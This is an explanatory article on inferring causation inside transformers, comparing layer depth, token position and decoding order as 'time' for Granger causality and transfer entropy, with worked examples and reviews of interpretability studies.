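# Which ordering counts as time when inferring causation inside transformers

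## What does a transformer compute, and which steps can affect which?

Many methods for inferring causes from data rely on order. A cause comes before its effect, so if two quantities rise and fall together, the one that changes later cannot be causing the earlier change. Granger causality, a statistical test used in economics and neuroscience, applies this idea by checking whether the past of one series improves predictions of another. Any such test needs an ordering of its data to serve as time, which for share prices or brain recordings is simply clock time.

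A transformer, the kind of neural network behind almost all large language models, has several orderings that could count as time. Its layers run in sequence from input to output. The tokens of the text, which are words or pieces of words, also form a sequence. As the model writes, it adds intermediate results for each token to a store called the key-value cache. Training changes the network in a long series of small steps. Which of two internal quantities came first can depend on the ordering used, and a researcher who picks the wrong ordering may infer a cause where there is none. Choosing among them requires knowing what the network computes and which intermediate results can affect which others.

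### From tokens to states

*From Tokens to Layers* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual form of the decoder-only design shared by models such as GPT, Llama and Qwen. The network takes a text and produces a probability for every possible next token. It first looks up each token's vector, a list of typically a few thousand numbers, in a learned table. A stack of layers, often several dozen, then revises these vectors one layer at a time. The vector at token position t after layer l is a state, written h(l,t), and h(0,t) is the vector from the table.

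Each layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from other positions. The MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small network of its own, then transforms the vector at each position separately. Both parts add their output to the vector that is already there, and this running sum at one position is the residual stream. With the layers renumbered to match the notation here, the equations that DeLise and Cromelin (2026), in *Thinking Outside the Box*, give for one layer are:

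u(l,t) = h(l−1,t) + Attn( h(l−1,1), …, h(l−1,t) )

h(l,t) = u(l,t) + MLP( u(l,t) )

After the last layer, L, the network converts h(L,t) into a score for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities for the token at position t+1.

Attention is a weighted average. Position t forms a query vector from its own state, and every position s up to and including t supplies a key vector and a value vector. The better a key matches the query, the more its value counts. Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2021), in *TeraPipe*, write this as a sum over s from 1 to t:

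Attn = Σ α(t,s) · W_V h(l−1,s), where α(t,s) = softmax of (W_Q h(l−1,t)) · (W_K h(l−1,s)) / √d

Here W_Q, W_K and W_V are learned matrices, d is the length of the vectors, and softmax makes the weights α positive and makes them sum to 1. The sum stops at s = t because a causal mask blocks every later position. Real models run many such attention heads in parallel in each layer.

Architectures vary in the details. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) describes a 7-billion-parameter model in which each layer's MLP acts directly on h(l−1,t), so it does not depend on that layer's attention. Most models also rescale vectors before attention and before the MLP. Neither detail changes which states of one layer feed which states of the next.

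The table and the matrices make up the network's weights. In each training step, an algorithm compares the model's predictions with the actual next tokens in a batch of text and shifts every weight slightly to make those tokens more probable. After training, the weights stay the same from one use to the next.

A trained model processes a request in two phases. Prefill runs the whole prompt through the model in one pass, layer by layer, with all positions computed in parallel. Decoding then produces the reply one token at a time, and each sampled token becomes the next input. Because the causal mask prevents later tokens from changing the keys and values of earlier ones, the system can compute these once and keep them in the key-value cache, which saves a lot of computation. *PrefillShare* (2026) describes both phases with a single function F, which takes new tokens and an existing cache and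 returns the next token and new cache entries. Prefill applies F to the whole prompt and an empty cache. Each decoding step applies F to the latest token and the current cache, and the system then appends the new entries to the cache.

### Which states can affect which on a fixed text

When a transformer receives the whole text in advance, as it does with a prompt, a document under analysis, or a batch of training data, the tokens are given and only the states remain to be computed. According to the layer equations, h(l,t) depends directly only on the states h(l−1,1) to h(l−1,t). Drawing an arrow for each of these dependencies gives a causal graph, in which arrows run from each quantity to those computed directly from it. McGrath and colleagues make this point in a heading, "the compute graph is the causal graph".

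Every arrow between states goes up exactly one layer and either stays at the same position or moves to a later one. So h(l,t) can affect h(l′,t′) only if l′ is greater than l and t′ is at least t. With full attention, a path exists in every such case. One such path stays at position t up to layer l′−1 and then moves to t′ in the last step.

A grid of 3 layers by 3 positions is small enough to check in full. Relative to the middle state, h(2,2), the other eight states divide as follows.

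| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 3 | no link | h(2,2) can affect it | h(2,2) can affect it |
| Layer 2 | no link | h(2,2) itself | no link |
| Layer 1 | can affect h(2,2) | can affect h(2,2) | no link |

The nine states form 36 pairs. A pair is ordered when the state in the higher layer sits at the same position as the other state or at a later one. There are three ways to choose two different layers and six ways to choose positions that fit, so 18 pairs are ordered. In the other 18, neither state comes before the other, either because both are in the same layer (nine pairs) or because the higher state sits at an earlier position (nine pairs). An ordering that leaves some pairs unordered is called a partial order. The proportion is similar at realistic sizes, with about 48 per cent of pairs ordered for 32 layers and 1,000 tokens.

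The nine pairs within a layer are the most likely to surprise a reader who pictures text flowing from left to right. h(2,1) does not affect h(2,3), even though position 1 comes first in the text, because both states draw on layer 1 and neither draws on the other. Li, Zhuang and colleagues note that positions within a transformer layer do not depend on each other, unlike in recurrent networks, an older design in which each position passes its result to the next within the same layer.

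A standard transformer is limited because a higher-layer state at an earlier position can't affect a lower-layer state at a later one. Fan, Lavril and colleagues (2020), in *Addressing Some Limitations of Transformers with Feedback Memory*, observed that a state can use the past only from lower layers, even when the model is generating text and has already computed the higher ones. They built the Feedback Transformer, which merges the states of all layers at each past position into one memory vector that every layer at later positions can read. They tested both designs on a random walk, where the model reads 100 moves and turns on a small grid and has to track the walker's location. The standard transformer reached 68 per cent accuracy and the Feedback Transformer 100 per cent. Each update to a stored location has to move up one layer in a standard transformer, so the model runs out of layers.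 The Feedback Transformer's extra connections make it less parallel, since it has to finish one position before it can start the next, even in training.

Some models have fewer arrows than the standard design. In sliding-window attention, each position attends only to the latest W positions, including itself. DeLise and Cromelin derive that information can therefore move at most W−1 positions in one layer and L(W−1) positions in L layers. On the small grid, a window of two positions removes the arrows from h(1,1) to h(2,3) and from h(2,1) to h(3,3), which leaves 16 ordered pairs. h(1,1) can still reach h(3,3) in two steps, through position 2.

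All of these counts concern possible influence. DeLise and Cromelin stress the difference between a path that the architecture provides and the information that a trained model sends along it. An attention weight may be close to zero, and a later layer may not use what it receives. The rule is therefore most useful for ruling out effects, because where there is no path, no training and no choice of input can create an effect as long as the text stays fixed.

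### What the sampled token adds

Decoding adds a causal arrow that a fixed text does not have. The top state h(L,t) sets the probabilities for the next token, a sampler draws one, and the embedding table turns it into h(0,t+1), the bottom state at the next position. *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision* (Tirosh, Amos and Geva, 2026) describes two channels between positions: attention, which carries information from lower layers to higher ones, and the sampled token, which is the only channel that carries information back down.

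This one arrow puts all 36 pairs of states in the grid in order, first by position and then by layer within each position. For example, h(3,1) and h(1,2) have no link on a fixed text, but in decoding h(3,1) determines the token at position 2, which determines h(1,2). Any state at one position can affect every state at the next by the same route, up to the top layer and then through the token. *Self-Orchestrating Language Models* (Jin, 2026) calls decoding a "total-order dependence chain" for this reason. In a total order, one member of every pair comes before the other.

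The total order comes from the procedure for generating text, and other procedures don't impose one. In one of Jin's systems, PASTA, the model marks parts of its answer as independent, and separate threads write them at the same time. Tokens in one thread cannot attend to tokens in another until the threads rejoin, so states in parallel threads have no order between them, even though the model generates every word.

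The token can also carry very little information from one position to the next. Tirosh and colleagues calculate that one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 can carry at most about 17 bits. A state of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each takes up more than 65,000 bits. Most of what the top layer holds at position t therefore cannot reach the lower layers at position t+1.

Many changes to the top state do not get through the channel, because they leave the sampled token unchanged. Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, model the sampled token as a function of the model's probabilities and a random noise value from outside the model. In their preferred version, the sampler adds noise to the logarithm of each token's probability and picks the token with the largest sum. Suppose that token A has probability 0.6 and token B 0.4, and the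 sampler picks A. If a change inside the model raises A's probability to 0.7 and the noise stays the same, the sampler picks A again, so the change has no further effect along this route. But even a small change can alter the rest of the text if it switches the choice to B.

The extra influence disappears when the text is fixed, even if the model wrote that text itself. If a researcher records a reply and feeds it back through the network, every token comes from outside, so h(3,1) no longer affects anything at position 2. Every state in this second run may match the original (up to rounding), but its causal graph has 18 ordered pairs instead of 36.

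An ordinary exchange with a chatbot mixes both cases. Within the prompt, the fixed-text rule applies. The top state at the last prompt position determines the first token of the reply, and through that token almost every state in the prompt can affect every state in the reply. The exceptions are the top-layer states at earlier prompt positions, which affect nothing because no layer above reads them and the system doesn't use their predictions, since the prompt already contains the next token.

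### Why the clock does not settle it

When neither of two states can affect the other, the order in which the hardware computes them can't break the tie, because that order depends on whether the model is in prefill or decoding. An example is h(2,7), the state at layer 2 and position 7, and h(5,3), the state at layer 5 and position 3. On a fixed text, neither can affect the other. Prefill finishes layer 2 for the whole prompt before it starts layer 5, so it computes h(2,7) first. Decoding finishes all layers at position 3 before position 7 exists, so it computes h(5,3) first. Both schedules produce the same states from the same text.

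*Optimal Scheduling Algorithms for LLM Inference* (2025) gives the reason for this freedom. A request specifies its prompt tokens, so the system can process them all at once or in chunks, but it must generate the reply tokens one after another. Engineers choose a prompt schedule for speed and cost. In chunked prefill, as Lee and colleagues describe it, the hardware runs one chunk, typically 256 or 512 tokens, through every layer before starting the next. Lee and colleagues propose layered prefill, which runs the whole prompt through one group of layers at a time and avoids repeatedly loading the same weights in some models. With 512-token chunks, chunked prefill computes layer 30 at position 100 before layer 1 at position 600, while layered prefill computes them in the opposite order.

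TeraPipe trains large models across many machines on a diagonal schedule. While one machine runs a group of layers on a slice of the text, the next machine runs the following group of layers on the preceding slice. Li, Zhuang and colleagues report that this made training a model the size of GPT-3 five times as fast without changing the model's accuracy.

In the smallest case, a grid of 2 layers by 2 positions, the partial order allows five sequences in which each of the four states is computed after the states it depends on. If the model has to generate the second token itself, only one sequence remains: h(1,1), h(2,1), h(1,2), h(2,2).

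Computer scientists met the same difficulty in networks of machines, where clocks drift and messages take time. Leslie Lamport's 1978 paper *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System* defines a relation called "happened before" that does not use physical clocks. Each process in the network is a sequence of events. Event a happened before event b if a comes earlier in the same process, if a is the sending of a message and b is its receipt, or if a chain of such links leads from a to b. Two events are concurrent if neither happened before the other. Lamport later traced the idea to special relativity, where observers can disagree about which of two events came first, and the only order they all share is that of possible causal influence.

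The definition fits a transformer closely. Each token position corresponds to a process, its layers to the events in that process, and each use of an earlier position by attention to a message. Lamport's three conditions then reproduce the reachability rule, and the 18 unordered pairs are concurrent events. Lamport also showed that a suitable numbering of the events always extends the partial order to a total order, that many numberings work, and that the events themselves determine only the partial order. Prefill, layered prefill and TeraPipe's diagonal are different extensions of the same partial order. The comparison is sometimes literal, since *Prefill/Decode-Aware Evaluation of LLM Inference on Emerging AI Accelerators* (2026) describes serving systems in which one set of machines runs prefill and sends the key-value cache to another set that runs decoding.

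A warning in Lamport's paper also applies to transformers. A person issues a request on one computer, then telephones a friend in another city, who issues a second request there. The network may number the second request before the first, because the call happened outside it. During decoding, the sampler similarly connects positions from outside the transformer, by turning the output at one position into the input at the next. Someone who draws only the arrows inside the transformer will therefore wrongly classify h(3,1) and h(1,2) as concurrent.

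### Interventions, common causes and cuts

Because schedules are arbitrary, knowing that one state was computed before another is weak evidence that it affected the other, even if the two correlate. For example, decoding computes h(3,1) before h(2,3), and over many texts the two will probably correlate because both depend on h(1,1), their common cause. But on a fixed text, neither affects the other. Transformers have many common causes because attention lets every state feed into all later positions one layer up.

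Researchers can separate the two explanations with an intervention, in which they set a quantity to a chosen value and observe what changes downstream. With the text fixed, overwriting h(3,1) with another vector leaves h(2,3) unchanged, but overwriting h(1,1) can change both h(3,1) and h(2,3). In activation patching, a common kind of intervention, the new value is the state that the same network computed on a different text. McGrath and colleagues, for instance, replaced the output of one attention layer with its output on 15 other prompts and measured the effect on the model's prediction.

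*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) defines a causal model as a set of variables and, for each variable, a function that computes its value from the others. Y is a parent of X if, for at least one setting of all the remaining variables, changing Y alone changes X. An intervention replaces the function for X with a constant. These definitions do not refer to time, and they even cover models with cycles, in which two variables depend on each other and neither could come first.

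An intervention requires the causal graph, because the graph determines which quantities must be recomputed and which keep their old values. For graphs without cycles, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, hold the chosen quantity at its new value and work out the others in any order that computes causes before their effects. On a fixed text, prefill order and decoding order both meet this condition and give the same answer.

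Choosing between fixed and generated text means choosing an intervention. When Chatzi and colleagues change a model's favourite colour from blue to purple, they replace one word of its reply. This removes the arrow from the top state to that token but lets later tokens change in response. Fixing the text removes that arrow at every position. An edit to h(2,1) therefore has no effect on h(1,3) if the recorded words stay in place, but may have a large one if the model generates a new continuation. Both results are correct, so an experimenter has to state which one they measured.

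The graph also depends on what counts as a quantity. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) draws one graph with attention heads and MLPs as nodes, and another with the individual units inside the MLPs as nodes. Across the models studied, the first has between 234 and 1,188 nodes, and the second has between 229,376 and 350,208. Arrows in such graphs can skip layers because whatever a component adds to the residual stream remains available to every later component. A circuit is a small part of the graph that researchers believe is responsible for a given behaviour.

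A cut is a set of quantities through which every causal path from one part of the graph to another must pass. Setting the quantities in a cut therefore determines everything the first part can do to the second. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) point out in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* that the states of all tokens at one layer of a transformer form a cut between input and output. They add that these states must be taken after the addition to the residual stream. The output of an MLP alone is not a cut, because the residual stream carries earlier results past it.

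The last token's state at a middle layer is not a cut either. On the small grid, the final prediction comes from h(3,3), and h(1,1) can affect it through h(2,2) without passing through h(1,3) or h(2,3). In experiments on Othello-GPT, a transformer that predicts moves in the board game Othello, researchers edited the model's internal record of the board at the last token only and checked whether the predicted moves changed to match the edited board. Editing a single layer had some effect, but editing several layers in succession worked better. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg attribute the difference to the earlier tokens, whose unedited states still passed information about the true board to the layers above.

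## What do tests based on time lags assume?

Researchers often have records of a system they cannot intervene on. An economist, for instance, cannot rerun a decade with different interest rates. Granger (1969), in *Investigating Causal Relations by Econometric Models and Cross-spectral Methods*, proposed a definition of causation for such cases. Under this definition, one series causes another if adding its past to all the other information in the universe improves predictions of the second series. Nobody has all that information, so Granger made the definition testable by using only a stated set of measured series and linear predictions.

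### Two measures of better prediction

With two series X and Y, the test for an influence of X on Y compares two regressions:

Y(t) = a₀ + a₁Y(t−1) + … + a_p Y(t−p) + e(t)

Y(t) = a₀′ + a₁′Y(t−1) + … + a_p′ Y(t−p) + b₁X(t−1) + … + b_p X(t−p) + e′(t)

The shorter regression predicts Y from its own last p values, and the longer one adds the last p values of X. The errors e and e′ are what each regression leaves unexplained. The usual measure of Granger causality is the logarithm of the ratio of their variances:

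F(X→Y) = ln( var(e) / var(e′) )

F is zero if X's past adds nothing and grows as it adds more.

Transfer entropy, which Thomas Schreiber introduced in 2000, drops the restriction to linear predictions. Schreiber, in *Measuring Information Transfer*, compares the probabilities of Y's next value with and without knowledge of X's past. Writing x⁻ and y⁻ for the past values of the two series, the formula is:

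T(X→Y) = Σ p(y(t), y⁻, x⁻) · log₂ [ p(y(t) | y⁻, x⁻) / p(y(t) | y⁻) ]

Transfer entropy from X to Y is the conditional mutual information I(Y(t); X⁻ | Y⁻), where X⁻ and Y⁻ are the pasts of X and Y. It equals H(Y(t) | Y⁻) − H(Y(t) | Y⁻, X⁻), where H is entropy, the uncertainty that remains about a quantity, measured in bits. For example, if X is a series of fair coin flips that Y copies one step later, then Y(t) = X(t−1). Y's past leaves one bit of uncertainty about its next value and X's past removes it, so the transfer entropy from X to Y is one bit. The transfer entropy from Y to X is zero.

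Barnett, Barrett and Seth (2009) proved in *Granger causality and transfer entropy are equivalent for Gaussian variables* that, for such variables, Granger causality (F) is twice transfer entropy (T) when both use natural logarithms. A Gaussian variable with variance v has entropy ½ ln(2πe·v). Transfer entropy is the difference between two such entropies, so the constant cancels, leaving T = ½ ln( var(e) / var(e′) ). If X's past reduces the error variance from 4 to 1, F is ln 4 and T is ln 2, or one bit.

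When the data are not Gaussian, transfer entropy can detect influences that a linear regression misses, but it is harder to estimate. Barnett and colleagues note that simple methods of dividing the data into bins often fail to converge to the right value. They also write that the only way to identify a system's physical causes unambiguously is to perturb it and observe the consequences. Without perturbation, inferring causation from better prediction requires several assumptions.

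### Order, spacing and simultaneous effects

Granger's theory relies "entirely on the assumption that the future cannot cause the past". The formulas use whatever index the researcher supplies as t, without testing this assumption. If someone reads the two coin-flip records backwards, each value of Y comes one step before the matching value of X. The transfer entropy is then one bit from Y to X and zero from X to Y, so the inferred direction reverses even though the mechanism is the same.

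The readings also have to be close enough together to separate a cause from its effect. Suppose the researcher keeps only every second reading of the coin flips. Y(2k) copies X(2k−1), which is now missing, so the influence doesn't appear in the data. If X changes slowly instead, X(2k) resembles the missing value, so the present value of X helps predict the present value of Y. Granger called this instantaneous causality and suggested that more frequent recording would remove much of it in economics.

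Slow sampling can also hide an intermediate step (*Causal Discovery from Subsampled Time Series Data by Constraint Optimization*, 2016). Suppose A is random at every step, A affects B one step later, and B affects C one step after that. If only every second step is recorded, A(t−2) predicts C(t) but B(t−2) is unrelated to C(t), so A seems to act on C directly and B seems to play no part. However, in the minimal model of *Detectability of Granger causality for subsampled continuous-time neurophysiological processes* (2016), with uncorrelated noise, no sampling interval produces a false influence in the reverse direction.

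A lag can be too long for a test to detect, as well as too short. If Y(t) = X(t−5) and the regression includes only the first three lags, it will miss the dependence. Butler, Machlanski and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Chronological Causal Discovery with Signal Processing*, found that both classical and recent methods are sensitive to the sampling rate and to the length of the window of past values.

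Effects with no delay are a separate problem, because the data may fit either direction equally well. Suppose X has variance 1 and Y(t) = X(t) + noise, where the noise also has variance 1. Now suppose instead that Y has variance 2 and X(t) = ½Y(t) + noise, where the noise has variance ½. Both models give the same variances and covariance, so if everything is Gaussian, they can't be distinguished with any amount of data. Some methods can identify the direction by using noise that is not Gaussian.

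Others assume that there are no simultaneous effects. Wang, Wang and Huang (2026) do this in *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner*, where they train transformers to forecast time series and use the models' gradients to recover which series affect which. They look for causes among the recorded series, not inside the transformer.

### Changing laws and hidden causes

A single history contains each moment only once, so researchers pool many steps to estimate the regressions or probabilities. This works if the same law holds at every step, a condition called stationarity. Suppose X is randomly +1 or −1, and Y(t) equals X(t−1) in the first half of the record and −X(t−1) in the second half. In a regression on the whole record, the two halves cancel and X appears to have no influence, although it determines Y throughout.

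These tests can also find false influences when the statistics of the series change over time. If two unrelated noisy series both shift to a higher level halfway through, the past of either one helps predict the other because it indicates whether the shift has happened. One remedy is to repeat the process many times and pool data from the same step across repetitions. *Measuring Information Processing in Neural Data* (Wollstadt, 2017) presents a fast way of doing this for brain recordings.

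Even with a stable law and the right order, a common cause that nobody measured can produce a perfect but false result. Let Z be a series of coin flips, which X copies after one step and Y after two:

X(t) = Z(t−1) and Y(t) = Z(t−2)

Then Y(t) = X(t−1) at every step. Someone who records only X and Y finds one bit of transfer entropy from X to Y, and the data look exactly like those from the earlier example, where Y copied X. But here, overwriting X would leave Y unchanged.

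If the researcher also records Z, they can add its past to both sides of the comparison. The transfer entropy from X to Y given Z is then zero, as it should be. But the transfer entropy from Z to Y given X is also zero, because X(t−1) already contains the value that Z would supply. If X copies Z with some noise, only Z improves the prediction once the other variable's past is included.

This conditional version is also called causation entropy. *Causal Network Inference by Optimal Causation Entropy* (2014) compared it with ordinary transfer entropy on several simple networks. In tree-shaped networks, where one series drives several branches, transfer entropy without suitable conditioning inferred many links that did not exist. Conditioning on everything soon becomes impractical because, as Wollstadt notes, an exhaustive search over all possible sources is computationally intractable.

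### When the next value is already fixed

Both measures need some randomness. If the past of a discrete series Y fully determines its next value, then H(Y(t) | Y⁻) is zero. Knowing X's past cannot reduce this uncertainty below zero, so T(X→Y) = 0 − 0 = 0 for every source X, no matter how strongly X acts on Y.

*Information Flows in Causal Networks* (Ay and Polani, 2006) gives an example of two switches, X and Y, that copy each other. At each step, X takes Y's last value and Y takes X's. If one starts at 0 and the other at 1, both alternate. Each switch's past values predict its next value perfectly, so the transfer entropy is zero in both directions, although every value comes from the other switch. Two switches that ignore each other and flip their own value at each step would produce the same records, so no calculation on the records alone can distinguish the two mechanisms.

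Granger accepted this limit and wrote that his theory is not relevant for variables without randomness. If X(t) = bt and Y(t) = c(t+1), then X(t) equals both X(t−1) + b and (b/c)·Y(t−1). The past of either variable therefore predicts X exactly, and Granger saw no way to decide whether Y is a cause of X.

With continuous values, determinism can instead make F infinite. This happens when X's past determines Y exactly and Y's own past does not, because var(e′) is then zero. Schreiber notes that transfer entropy also diverges under deterministic coupling.

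Near-determinism weakens the result gradually. Suppose Y(t) = ½X(t−1) + noise with variance 1, and X(t) equals Y(t) plus independent noise with variance s. Y's own past then predicts its next value with error variance 1 + s/4, and adding X's past reduces this to 1. The transfer entropy is half a bit for s = 4 and about 0.007 bits for s = 0.04, yet in both cases a one-unit change in X moves the next value of Y by half a unit. *Correlation-induced suppression of Granger causality and Gaussian transfer entropy* (2026) derives a penalty for correlation that applies to both measures.

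These cases matter for transformers because the text fully determines every state in a network with fixed weights, so any randomness has to come from the choice of texts or the sampling of tokens.

### Prediction or effect?

James, Barnett and Crutchfield (2015), in *Information Flows?*, object to the interpretation of transfer entropy as a flow of information from one series to another. Their main example uses exclusive-or (XOR), an operation that gives 1 if its two inputs differ and 0 if they match. X is a series of coin flips, and Y(t) is the XOR of X(t−1) and Y(t−1). The transfer entropy from X to Y is one bit, which suggests that X sends Y one bit per step. But X's past alone says nothing about Y's next value, and neither does Y's past alone. Only the two together determine it, so assigning the whole bit to X is arbitrary. (A linear Granger test finds no influence at all here, because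 Y's next value is uncorrelated with each past value.)

In their other example, a third series Z(t) is the XOR of X(t−1) and Y(t−1), where X and Y are independent coin flips. The transfer entropies from X to Z and from Y to Z are both zero, although X and Y together determine Z. Conditioning each transfer entropy on the other input raises it to one bit, which makes two bits in total, but each value of Z contains only one.

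James and colleagues trace both results to a misreading of conditioning as simple subtraction. Conditioning on Y's past removes information that both sources share, but it also adds information that appears only when they are combined. Such joint effects are common in a transformer, where an attention weight depends on a query from one position and a key from another. James and colleagues still accept transfer entropy as a measure of how much one series reduces uncertainty about another.

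Ay and Polani define an alternative, which they call information flow, in terms of interventions. A hat marks a variable that the experimenter has set, and S is a set of other variables held in place:

I(X→Y | Ŝ) = Σ p(s) · p(x | ŝ) · p(y | x̂, ŝ) · log₂ [ p(y | x̂, ŝ) / Σ_x′ p(x′ | ŝ) · p(y | x̂′, ŝ) ]

The numerator is the probability of y after the experimenter sets X to x. The denominator is the average of that probability over the values that X would otherwise take. If setting X makes no difference to Y, the two are equal and the logarithm is zero. The flow is one bit for the switches that copy each other and zero for the switches that flip themselves.

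In another of Ay and Polani's examples, X and Y both copy a random bit W, and the output Z is the XOR of X and Y. Since X and Y always match, Z is always 0 and correlates with nothing. But if an experimenter holds Y at 0, Z equals X, which copies W, so the flow from W to Z is one bit. Wang and colleagues exclude such cancellations with an assumption called faithfulness. They argue that it generally holds because, in linear Gaussian models, exact cancellation requires very special coefficients.

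Information flow shows whether changing X would change Y, but it does not settle how to divide credit between inputs. In the XOR examples, each input controls the output while the other is held fixed, so each gets a full bit. James and colleagues conjecture that this measure also mixes separate and joint influences.

Years before the critique by James and colleagues, Lizier and Prokopenko (2008) argued in *Differentiating information transfer and causal effect* that transfer entropy and Ay and Polani's information flow are both useful but measure different things. Transfer entropy measures how much a source helps to predict the target, while information flow measures how much changing the source would change the target. They compared the two in a cellular automaton, a row of cells that are each 0 or 1, where each cell's next value depends on its own value and those of its two neighbours.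 Under the rule they chose, most of the row settles into a repeating background, and small patterns called gliders move across it.

In the background, a cell's last 16 values predict its next value almost perfectly, so transfer entropy from the neighbours is nearly zero. But information flow is about as strong there as in the gliders, because changing a neighbour would change the cell. Averaged over the whole automaton, the information flow from one neighbour was 0.523 bits, while the transfer entropy was 0.080 bits, or 0.193 bits when also conditioned on the other neighbour.

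When Lizier and Prokopenko shortened the cell's past from 16 values to the one that acts directly on the next, while still conditioning on the other neighbour, transfer entropy rose to 0.521 bits, almost the same as the flow. So transfer entropy can approximate a causal effect if the researcher conditions on exactly the right causes, but these are usually what the researcher wants to find. Lizier and Prokopenko also tested a cell two places away, too far to affect the target in one step. Without conditioning, its transfer entropy was still positive because it correlated with the true neighbour. A researcher could similarly mistake correlation for an effect between two transformer states with no path between them.

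On this view, transfer entropy is a sound measure of prediction, but it does not by itself support the causal claims its users often want to make. For example, *Learning in Feedforward Neural Networks Accelerated by Transfer Entropy* (Moldovan, Cataron and Andonie, 2021) repeats this distinction between prediction and causation, then uses transfer entropy between neurons, recorded over training, to establish causal relationships.

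### A microprocessor with known wiring

Researchers can check such tests against the truth on a computer chip. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulation of the MOS 6502, the processor of the Apple I. They knew how all 3,510 transistors were connected and could record every one while the chip ran the video games *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*.

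To imitate recordings of brain regions for the Granger test, they added up transistor switching in each of five areas of the chip and smoothed the totals slightly over time. Two areas belonged to the decoder, which interprets instructions, and the other three covered the status bits, the registers and the accumulator, which hold intermediate values. For each game, they cut the signals into 100 one-millisecond stretches and fitted regressions with 20 lags, conditioning on the other areas.

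The test correctly found that the decoder affected the status bits and that the registers affected the accumulator. But in *Donkey Kong* it also found communication between the two parts of the decoder, which work independently. In *Pitfall* it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers. Jonas and Kording concluded that the method gave limited insight into how the processor works.

The simulation supplied an exact time for every reading, so the order of events was known. Other assumptions were violated, because the processor is deterministic and five regional totals leave out most of what passes between its transistors. Jonas and Kording did not work out which violation caused which error, and a finer choice of signals might have done better. Still, the test produced wrong arrows despite a correct clock and complete access to the device.

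Jonas and Kording also forced one transistor at a time to stay on and checked whether each game still drew its first frame. For 1,560 transistors, all three games failed, and for 186, only one failed. The effects are real, but Jonas and Kording warn against concluding that the chip has transistors specific to *Donkey Kong*, because the transistors carry out simple operations, such as addition, that a particular game happens to need. An intervention can show that a part matters for an outcome without showing what the part computes.

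### What an ordering has to supply

A transformer's states have two indices, layer and position, while a lag-based test has a single index t. Any ordering that replaces t must give each variable a series of values, so that "the next value of Y" is defined. A researcher can step through the layers, treating each position as a variable, or step through the text, treating each layer as a variable. Running the network on many texts can supply the repetitions needed to estimate a law that changes from step to step, but the researcher still has to decide which state counts as the next value of which variable.

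Each variable also needs a meaningful past, because both measures test how much X adds to what Y's past already predicts. If earlier values of Y do not affect later ones, the comparison no longer accounts for Y's memory, and any correlation between those values has another cause. If Y's earlier values completely determine its next value, every source scores zero.

The measured past must also form a cut between everything earlier and Y's next value, meaning that every causal path between them passes through a measured value. Otherwise, an unmeasured earlier value can act as a hidden common cause. In the example where X copies Z after one step and Y copies it after two, recording all three series is not enough if the test uses only one lag. The arrow from Z(t−2) to Y(t) skips step t−1, so X(t−1), which copies Z(t−2), still looks like the cause. Using two lags of Z completes the cut, and X's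 apparent influence disappears.

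## Can layer depth stand in for time?

When a transformer processes a fixed text, the states in each layer directly affect only those in the next, so no later layer can affect an earlier one. A researcher who uses layer depth as time therefore knows from the architecture that the future cannot cause the past, whereas an economist has to assume this.

Ordering by depth also lets a test include the complete past with a single lag. If H(l) stands for the states of layer l at all positions, earlier layers can affect H(l) only through H(l−1), so a test that includes all of H(l−1) needs no older layers.

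Depth is less informative about single states. On the grid of 3 layers by 3 positions, 27 pairs of states lie in different layers. Depth orders all 27, but a path links only 18 of them. For example, depth places h(2,3) before h(3,1), although neither can affect the other. During decoding, depth can even reverse the true direction, because h(3,1) helps choose the next token and so affects h(1,2), which depth places earlier.

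A lag-based test also cannot detect any influence if it conditions on the complete past. H(l−1) fully determines every state in layer l, so once the test includes all of H(l−1), no other source can improve the prediction and every transfer entropy is zero. The test therefore has to use parts of layers, such as single positions or attention heads, and leave out some of the past.

### Studies that treat layers as time steps

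*Transformer Dynamics* (Fernando and Guitchounts, 2025) uses layer depth in place of time. The approach comes from neuroscience, where researchers describe the joint activity of many neurons as a path through space. Fernando and Guitchounts acknowledge that a transformer, unlike a recurrent network, has no built-in dynamics over time. They ran 1,000 short passages of text through Llama 3.1 8B and recorded the residual stream at the last token twice in each of the 32 layers, once before attention and once before the MLP. Each passage gave 64 steps of 4,096 numbers each.

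Each of the 4,096 numbers in the residual stream tended to correlate strongly with its own value at the next step, with correlations above 0.8 even in the earliest layers. When Fernando and Guitchounts plotted a number against its rate of change over the layers, the curve made an average of 10.74 full turns. When they shuffled the layers, the average fell to about zero. This control shows that the values follow a pattern along the depth of the network, but not that one value produces the next. The residual stream is a running sum, so neighbouring values stay close whenever a layer adds little.

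Fernando and Guitchounts also intervened on the states. They reduced them to two dimensions, laid a grid of points over that plane, and replaced the state at a chosen layer with a vector rebuilt from one of the points. In the full paper, the path recovered best after changes at layers 7, 15 and 23, and worst after changes at the first and last layers. In a later conference abstract, they reported that the states moved back towards the originals after changes at layers 0 and 7, but in other directions after changes at later layers. The two accounts conflict on layer 0 and the middle layers, so the evidence that the path corrects itself is weak. The analysis also covers only the last token, where attention keeps bringing in information from earlier positions, so a return to the usual path may come from that information rather than from the token's own earlier states.

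*Examining Information Flows Within Transformer Models Using Transfer Entropy* (Barham, 2025) proposes transfer entropy as a way to map information flows between a transformer's components and defends it against its critics. *MLP Can Be A Good Transformer Learner* (2024) uses the same name for a different calculation. It measures the entropy of a target layer's output in a vision transformer, disables an attention layer further down, and measures the entropy again. The method then removes the attention layers that make the least difference to the final output. Because it changes the network instead of conditioning on past values, it is an intervention and needs no time axis.

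The most explicit proposal comes from Mechanistic Validity, an online framework from 2026 for judging claims about circuits. It collects existing methods and sets out what each can establish. In Mechanistic Validity's *C07 — Granger Causality*, the layer index is the time axis. With A_i(l) for the activation of head i at layer l, head i Granger-causes head j if:

Var( A_j(l+k) | A_j(l+k−1) ) > Var( A_j(l+k) | A_j(l+k−1), A_i(l) )

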